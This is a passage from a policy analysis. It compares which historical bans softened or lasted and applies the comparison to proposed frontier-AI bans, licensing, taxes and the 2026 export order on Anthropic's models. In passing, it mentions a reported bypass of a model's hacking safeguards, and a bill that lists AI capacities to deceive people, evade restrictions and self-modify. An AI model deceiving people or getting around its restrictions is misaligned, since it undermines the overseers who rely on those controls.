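| Lawn darts | Held | no | no | no | ? | no | no | yes | yes | ? | no |
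| Colonial opium | Held | yes | yes | ? | yes | no | no | yes | no | ? | no |
| Money games, India | New in 2025 | yes | ? | no | yes | ? | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Lawn darts were heavy, metal-tipped darts that people threw across a garden. American shops could sell them to adults with a warning label until 1988, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned them after three children died. In that row, the label rule is the "draft" and other garden games are the substitute.

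None of the ten conditions is clearly present in all nine bans that eased. The most common are demand, hidden violations and a drafted replacement, each clearly present in seven. The pause on risky virus research ended even though only a few laboratories wanted to do the experiments, and Thailand opened its cannabis market without a replacement law.

Each of those three conditions also appears in at least three of the other six cases. People bought opium, online games and CFCs in large quantities, and governments were already taxing, licensing or selling them when the bans began. A drafted replacement probably makes a ban easier to lift without giving anyone a reason to do so.

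Forgone revenue is a weaker predictor of which bans soften. Alcohol is the only clear case, so the need for tax revenue during the Depression helps explain the repeal of Prohibition in 1933 but is a poor guide to how bans usually end.

### Bans that last and bans that work

In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) compared international bans on activities such as piracy, slavery and drug trafficking. He argued that a ban's success in suppressing an activity depends partly on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. A ban can stay in force without suppressing the activity. The colonial opium bans, for example, outlived the empires that made them, although people went on selling opium and then heroin.

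*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that inspectors can visit declared chemical plants but have no such power over biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, nevertheless rate both bans as generally successful, with some exceptions. *The Tragedy of Productivity* attributes the restraint to the limited military value of both kinds of weapon, and Scharre and Lamberth add the fear that an enemy would reply in kind. If they are right, secrecy mostly makes cheating possible and does less to bring about repeal.

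Three of the five bans that held have exemptions, though an exemption seems to have weakened the ban on cannabis. Vaccine laboratories may grow dangerous germs, and makers of asthma inhalers could keep using CFCs for years. More than 38 countries ban or restrict the insecticide DDT, but a 2001 treaty still lets governments use it against disease-carrying mosquitoes (Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?*). None of these groups stood to gain much from a wider market, whereas a medical cannabis shop already has the product, premises and staff to sell to everyone.

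Scharre and Lamberth offer some support from the history of war. They find that complete bans on a weapon have mostly lasted, while rules that allowed submarines or bombers in some circumstances collapsed once fighting began. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions complicate this pattern, because negotiators wrote exceptions into the definitions of the banned weapons. Australia, for example, made sure that the cluster munitions treaty would not cover an artillery shell it wanted to keep.

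An organized industry willing to accept rules is a better sign that a ban will soften than an exemption is. Such an industry was present in six of the nine bans that eased and in none of the five that held. The exception is India, where Parliament banned an industry even though it was heavily taxed.

The presence of good substitutes best separates bans that lasted from bans that eased. Good substitutes were present in four of the five bans that lasted and clearly present in none of the nine that eased. If four cases were picked at random from the fourteen, all four would be lasting bans only about once in 200 tries.

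That result is less impressive because the coder knew the outcomes, and once a ban has lasted, whatever people used instead tends to look like a good substitute. For cloning and germ weapons, it is also hard to tell whether people had good alternatives or just didn't much want the banned thing. That leaves CFCs as the only case where a substitute seems to have overcome strong demand.

*Anarchist Automation* (2026) suggests that a harmful product is replaced when a substitute costs less than twice as much, regulators can credibly enforce the rules, and the cost of switching falls on a few producers. PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, do not meet these conditions and remain in use. The result of the price test depends on whether one compares the chemicals or the finished products. DuPont's replacements for CFCs would have failed if compared by the pound, but refrigerant is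 such a small part of a car's price that they added little to what drivers paid.

Having few suppliers does not seem to be enough to make a ban last. Nvidia and AMD make most of the restricted chips and used their position to negotiate exceptions, while DuPont had another product to sell.

There is little evidence on whether the risk of irreversible damage makes bans last. A leaked virus could start a pandemic, yet the first US pause on research into such viruses ended. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nuclear weapons cause more suffering and more lasting harm than chemical ones, and that governments keep them because they are uniquely effective. Whether a weapons ban lasts seems to depend more on how useful the weapon is to governments than on how terrible it is.

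### Why the maps differ

Caulkins gives good reason to doubt the simpler theory that bans fall together as societies grow more permissive. About half the American states allow casinos, but they do not closely match the states with commercial cannabis. Alaska and California legalized cannabis early but held out against sports betting. North Carolina allows sports betting but, when he wrote in 2025, did not allow even medical marijuana.

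He compares the maps without measuring the overlap, but a rough count supports him. By the end of 2025, 21 of the 24 states that had legalized cannabis for all adults also had some form of legal sports betting. About 40 of the 50 states had it, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 19.

States that moved early on same-sex marriage and assisted dying often moved early on cannabis too, and largely the same states have expanded access to abortion. Shared moral views probably explain some of this, but they don't explain gambling, where the industry and neighboring states seem to matter more. Across countries, the pattern can reverse. Caulkins finds that support for surrogacy tends to go with strict drug laws, and that Russia and Belarus allow paid surrogacy while many European countries ban it.

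*Global directions of change in moral norms* covers 33 moral issues in 94 societies and finds that a single factor predicts how opinion moves, namely how well people can defend a position by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty. The finding concerns attitudes, though, and laws often lag behind attitudes or depend on who is lobbying. Opinion can therefore drift in a general direction while laws still differ from one market to the next.

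### What replaces a ban

The conditions that end a ban are a poor predictor of what replaces it. Quebec, Uruguay and Colorado all had demand for cannabis and illegal sellers who were hard to catch, but each replaced its ban with a different system.

Much seems to depend on who is ready to supply the product when the ban ends. New Hampshire had no lawful lottery companies in 1964, so the state ran its own lottery. Casinos and online betting firms were ready in 2018, and states licensed them.

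The purpose of the original ban also affects the rules that replace it. The encryption rules of 2000 kept the technical reviews that intelligence agencies valued, and the rules for altered bacteria focused on containment. Levies are common where the state wants money, as Congress did in 1933.

The United States could not put a levy on exports of American encryption software because the Constitution bans taxes on exports. Nvidia's chips pass through customs as imports, but the software could not. The encryption case therefore doesn't show that bans on technical capabilities generally turn into licenses rather than levies.

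Sometimes almost nothing replaces a ban. Thailand's open market had so few rules that complaints about it soon helped to close it.

### Studies of abandoned technologies

A larger set of cases, coded by people who did not know the outcomes, would be a much better test. Several researchers have collected cases, but none has used them to test the conditions above.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but did not. By October 2023 it had investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It had also listed CFCs, genetically modified crops and various weapons as plausible cases, but had not yet studied them (AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*).

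AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulation backs them. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth of that, yet opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good.

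The group's main doubt about its own work is whether anyone in particular was really tempted. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people slightly, and no company can charge them for it. This suggests that another condition to code is whether the gains from lifting a ban go to a few people who can organize. The project also chose cases in which people held back. Without matching cases in which they did not, it cannot show which features made the difference.

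A ban may also be more likely to last if the technology doesn't exist yet. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing the spread of one that exists. The table can't test this, because human cloning is its only ban on something nobody is known to have done.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks that lists like these undercount restraint, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he describes dozens of examples, including radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned. In England, inventors and investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has also compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. Most are projects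 that governments dropped, rather than bans on people who want to go ahead.

In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), the writer Kevin Kelly found about 40 large-scale prohibitions of technology in the past thousand years. He argued that such bans only postpone a technology, for shorter and shorter periods.

Kelly's chart includes only prohibitions that had ended, so recent bans would look short even if bans lasted as long as ever. A ban that began in 1980 could appear only if it had ended by 2006, after at most 26 years, while one that began in 1500 could have lasted 500. The dates are also uncertain. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, whereas Scharre and Lamberth put the ban at about 250 years.

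*On the Road to Permissiveness?*, by Knill, Adam and Hurka, comes closest to a cross-market study of laws. It traces how European countries changed their rules on cannabis, sports betting, handguns, prostitution and several other moral questions over recent decades, but it does not cover technical capabilities. *An anatomy of digital technology bans* (Iglesias Keller and Appelman, 2026) does cover technology, but it classifies the arguments people make for bans rather than what ends them.

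### How far to trust the comparison

Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, but the table has only fifteen cases, so many explanations would fit them equally well. *Anarchist Automation* has the same weakness. It codes only six cases, says that they cannot test the idea, and calls for at least thirty with independent coders.

Famous cases also get more attention than dull ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) identifies 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. Caulkins notes that successful bans are easy to overlook because they cause so little trouble. Including these overlooked bans could change the results in either direction. American bans on consumer fireworks, for example, seem to have reduced eye injuries without creating much of an illegal market, yet states have lifted nearly all of them.

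Nine of the fifteen cases are American, which probably exaggerates how much neighboring jurisdictions influence whether a ban lasts. Americans can drive to a state with different laws without stopping at a border, and the states compete for the same taxpayers. The lottery studies are the best evidence on this influence because they include both states that kept their bans and states that gave them up. A study of technology bans would need to cover both outcomes too.

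The federal ban on most intoxicating hemp products is a fairer test than any case in the table because its outcome is still undecided. It is due to take effect on December 11, 2026, despite strong demand and an industry that is asking for regulation instead. Senator Rand Paul and Representative James Comer have asked President Trump to support a one-year delay (The Cannabis Report UK's *US Republicans urge Trump to delay hemp THC ban* (2026)). Based on the pattern in the table, the ban should soften. If it is still in force several years from now, without a licensing system, that would count against the idea that an organized industry willing to accept rules can usually get them.

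## What has been proposed and tried for frontier AI

No government has banned the development of frontier AI. Since 2025, campaigners and members of Congress have proposed bans, permits and taxes for it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export powers against two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off worldwide for more than two weeks.

### Bans with conditions for lifting them

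In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology executives and researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

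The statement does not specify who would decide when those conditions hold. A poll could measure public support, but scientific consensus about the safety of a system nobody has built is much harder to establish. The ban could therefore last indefinitely, which many signers would probably accept.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a ban could operate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The draft treaty would limit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

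Companies had already passed the upper limit when the draft came out. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

The draft also requires anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where the approval rule starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts.

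A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser over time because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, whereas a fixed limit on encryption key length became stricter as computers got faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, well below the ban's threshold. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. The researchers concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think limiting only compute would fail.

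The treaty has no end date. Its conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a field of safety research with years of success, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Such a project is closer to a state monopoly than to a system of permits for private companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

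### A ban, a pause and a license in one bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

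The first part of the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes this definition broader than the usual one, and a prosecutor might argue that the best models of 2026 already meet it.

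The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

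The Sanders-Casar bill already contains a licensing system, since it combines a permanent ban with a system of charters. The 2026 federal policy on virus research is similar, banning the most dangerous projects outright and requiring review of less dangerous ones. If the bill passed, lobbying would probably focus on the boundary between the ban and the charter system.

The end condition also gives opponents and supporters of AI some control over how long the pause lasts. If Congress refused to fund the department, or the Senate refused to confirm its leaders, the pause could continue for years without a vote to extend it. Congress ended legal horse slaughter similarly, by not funding inspectors. An administration that wanted AI development to resume could staff the department quickly and write lenient rules.

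People who violate the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### The dispute over precursor traits

The bill bans more than superintelligence. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them. The six include the capacity to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to get around restrictions to hack into computers, and to modify the system's own functions.

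Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that this list would outlaw AI that people already use. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. By the sponsors' description, the leading laboratories' current products would be illegal under the bill. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill bans systems for what they could do, even if they have caused no harm.

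The first objection is strong. If the precursor ban covers every frontier model, the department would have nothing at the frontier to charter, and the pause would be pointless. The sponsors' summary suggests that they expected some frontier models to qualify, because the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might then train a model, remove the banned traits and apply for approval. But the ban covers development and possession, so the model would be illegal until the developer had removed those traits. Congress could fix this by letting the department authorize such work, which would replace another part of the ban with licensing.

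The objection to banning AI systems for what they could do is weaker. Governments license explosives and dangerous germs because of the harm they could do, and waiting for harm makes little sense if it could be irreversible.

Sanders mainly argues that company leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, so letting them make it more powerful would be irresponsible. He told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar said that letting companies set their own commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He also said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs.

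Some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders's bill directs the government to seek an agreement and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the domestic pause does not depend on reaching an agreement. Sanders cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can agree (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

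Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not define recursive self-improvement, so the narrower bill would need to define it.

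Sanders had already tried to slow AI by stopping data center construction. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March as S. 4214, would halt the building and upgrading of large AI data centers until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, ensuring that the public shares in the industry's wealth, and protecting residents and the environment from new data centers. One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Unlike the local pauses on data centers, this one would not expire, and lifting it would take as many votes as any other repeal. The bill openly uses a ban on data center construction to obtain licensing of AI products and something like a levy on the industry.

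### Review before release

Other bills would let development continue while requiring companies to submit models for inspection. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the most advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Developers would have to take part and disclose material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) (LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it (BillTrack50).

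Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a lighter system in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the agency could offer guidance but could not block the release or make the company fix anything. The encryption rules of January 2000 were slightly stricter, since they gave officials 30 days to object.

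The minimum fine under Warner's bill is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. A company spending $3 billion a year on AI could skip the review and pay the fine for about 1 percent of that spending. The minimum alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though the court could impose more and few companies would want a public fight with the National Security Agency.

Warner's bill covers models based on what they can do, as measured by tests that a federal board chooses. This avoids the problem with a fixed compute limit, but a developer may not know whether the law covers a model until late in its development.

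The most detailed of the review bills is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the size of the company:

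| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The bill licenses assessors rather than developers. To get a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods can establish whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An assessor loses its license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem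 and the developer ignored its advice.

This gives assessors a reason to be strict, which ordinary auditors often lack because they are paid by the companies they audit. The compute limit is a weaker part of the design. Commerce Department officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it, even though better algorithms are reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. The law would not cover a company that reached dangerous capabilities with less than 10²⁶ operations until Congress changed it.

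Leading AI companies have proposed a private regulator instead, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with them. India planned a similar arrangement for online money games, abandoned it over conflicts of interest, and then banned the games.

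### Taxes on AI

In June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). Cappelletti describes it as a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public investment fund. If companies paid in shares, the public would own part of the industry. The government would then benefit when the companies it regulates do well, as a state does when it runs a lottery. A fund that owned shares in every large developer would at least have no reason to favor one over another.

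A token tax would charge for the use of language models, which process text as pieces of words called tokens. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that companies might pay about 3 percent of the revenue from each use. The government could also charge a fixed sum per token or tax the computing itself. As with cannabis, the choice matters because prices fall. If the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to $2, a 3 percent levy would drop from 30 cents to 6 cents, while a fixed levy of $1 would rise from a tenth of the price to half.

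These taxes would share the gains from AI or make up for lost wages. They would do little about catastrophic risk, because they would apply the same rate to dangerous and harmless models. A tax on training compute would target that risk better, since larger training runs generally produce more capable models. But by Weitzman's argument, a limit would work better than a tax if the danger rises sharply past some unknown point.

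Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S. 5054) is milder. An AI data center without a green-building certificate would lose the right to deduct equipment costs early. At the 21 percent corporate rate, deducting $1 billion of equipment immediately saves $210 million in tax in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves $42 million a year, which adds up to the same total, so the company loses only the use of the money in the meantime.

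None of the seven bills described here had become law by early December 2026. Those still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The export order on Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump, acting without Congress, signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

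Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person could have access to the Fable or Mythos models. This included foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Press reports linked the letter to a way of bypassing the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

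Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Netscape had the same difficulty in the 1990s, when most Americans got the weak encryption meant for foreigners. Export rules on software that anyone can reach online tend to affect domestic customers too.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a group of "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the ban began. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious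 activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that Congress does not think the department has that authority now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. As with encryption, the government relaxed its controls before the courts had settled whether they were lawful.

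Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the order's breadth unprecedented and noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic. The Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were in court over the label. OpenAI's experience counts somewhat against that speculation. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that it was cleared for a broad launch on July 8. But OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, so the two cases don't settle whether the government treated the companies alike.

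### Voluntary review or licensing

The administration defended the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, said the government had assessed the risks itself. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said "is-informed" letters do not need the review by other departments that license applications get. He expected more rules on model releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Asked what would happen if the next company did not come forward voluntarily, he said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

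That answer is the best evidence for critics who say the system amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that the threat makes the voluntary arrangement compulsory in practice. It worries that a president could use secret approvals to favor a friendly company or give one political party early access to a powerful model. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to the June order but also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

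No federal statute forbids releasing a frontier model without approval, so this is not strictly licensing. A company can refuse the review, but the department can back it with an export order issued in a day. For a company planning a launch, the difference from licensing may be small. The evidence that companies now wait for approval is still thin, consisting mainly of one order and one delayed launch, both within a month.

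The White House took a softer line in public that autumn. In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this to mean the United States would stay with self-regulation.

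The administration finalized the framework for the review in August but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big companies have read it, that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wants it made public. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, listed in *The Many Open Questions* basic matters that were still unclear, including which models it covers. A small developer therefore cannot tell whether it needs to show the government its next model, and outsiders cannot count how many releases officials have delayed.

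## How frontier AI compares with the earlier cases

No government has banned frontier AI development, so coding it against the ten conditions requires a hypothetical ban. The one used here is an American law that would forbid companies to train models more capable than today's but let people keep using existing ones.

### Demand, revenue and rivals

Private demand for AI is very large. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI alone was nearing $70 billion. Anthropic's rate was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Together the companies now take in roughly $150 billion a year, though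 they may not count revenue the same way. These sales are weaker evidence of pressure on the imagined ban, which would stop only new models. They grew while the companies kept releasing better products, and nobody knows what customers would pay if the products stopped improving.

Forgone revenue is still small. The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so a levy would have to raise about $50 billion to meet the 1 percent test. The 3 percent levy that Amodei suggested would raise $4.5 billion on current sales, and reaching $50 billion would take a third of the two companies' revenue. But their revenue has grown about fivefold this year, and after two more years of such growth a 3 percent levy would raise more than $110 billion.

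People can lawfully train frontier models in other countries, above all China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. North Carolina lost lottery ticket sales to Virginia, but a country that stops developing AI while its rival continues may also fear losing a war. Only a treaty that every capable country obeyed would remove this condition.

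### Companies that would accept rules

AI developers have organized and say they would accept regulation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) asks for a federal framework and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, all three leading developers have published plans for a federal law. Companies have also lobbied against particular regulations, and one apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026).

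A freeze would leave some of these companies in financial trouble. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and about half of it falls due by the end of 2030. The total equals eleven years of revenue at the current rate, so the company has to keep growing. DuPont could accept the CFC ban because it sold the replacements at higher prices, but an AI company that could not improve its models would probably have to cut prices to compete with rivals selling similar products.

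The imagined ban would have a very large exemption. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a ban could leave ChatGPT and self-driving cars alone. They would also exempt medical AI, with oversight, if it avoided "dangerous generality". Companies selling existing models would then have the data centers, staff and customers for new ones. They would be like medical cannabis shops, which were ready to sell to every adult, rather than the inhaler makers who could keep using CFCs.

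Few companies supply frontier AI. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing frontier models in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers in China.

Whether frontier AI has substitutes is the hardest condition to code. Yudkowsky and Soares think society is mostly not asking for new AI and could spend years finding uses for the AI it already has. But sales have grown fast, which suggests that businesses want better models, and today's models would look like poor substitutes if foreign ones kept improving. The risk of irreversible damage is also uncertain, because experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic.

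The table compares these codes with strong encryption, where controls eased, and CFCs, where the ban held. The "draft" row is marked "yes" for AI because several licensing bills are already before Congress.

| Condition | Frontier AI, late 2026 | Strong encryption | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden | no, for now | yes | no |
| Revenue | no | no | no |
| Nearby | yes | yes | yes |
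| Exempt | yes | yes | yes |
| Industry | yes | yes | no |
| Draft | yes | yes | yes |
| Substitute | ? | no | yes |
| Few | yes | no | yes |
| Irreversible | ? | ? | no |

Frontier AI shares seven of its ten codes with CFCs and seven with encryption. Like CFCs, it has few suppliers and visible violations, and like encryption, it has an industry that asks for rules. In the fifteen earlier cases, an industry willing to accept rules and the lack of a good substitute were the better signs that a ban would soften, while having few suppliers made little difference. This suggests that a ban on frontier AI would soften, unless customers find existing models a good enough substitute. The prediction is weak because fifteen cases is a small sample and two of AI's codes are uncertain.

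### How long large training runs will stay visible

Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why governments could police a ban today. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. Officials could find big clusters through sales records and electricity use, without a tip from a defector.

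Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, objects in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that data centers also stream films, mine bitcoin and process shopping orders, so seeing one proves nothing. This is a good objection to relying on satellite photographs alone, but it matters less for a system that tracks AI chips, which are expensive and specialized. The harder problem is that the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Barnett says the tools for telling these uses apart have to advance beyond prototypes. If governments did not trust those tools, they might have to switch the chips off, and people would lose existing AI services too.

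Barnett expects this visibility to fade for several reasons, mainly because training a model to a given capability takes less compute each year. Estimates of the annual reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the next table shows how long the requirement would take to fall to the two thresholds in his institute's draft treaty. The largest cluster that the treaty would leave unmonitored could complete a training run of 10²² operations in about a week.

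| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The range is too wide to plan around, and a ban might slow the trend by stopping the large experiments that help researchers find better methods. But even the slowest rate would make a fixed compute limit ineffective within a decade, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research. The research restrictions would be harder to enforce. Inspectors might interview the fairly small number of leading researchers, but that would achieve little if AI systems did the research.

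The chips are also spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile them, and few would want foreign inspectors in their military data centers. Developers are learning to train one model across many small clusters connected by the internet. Regulators could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but both measures would affect many more people.

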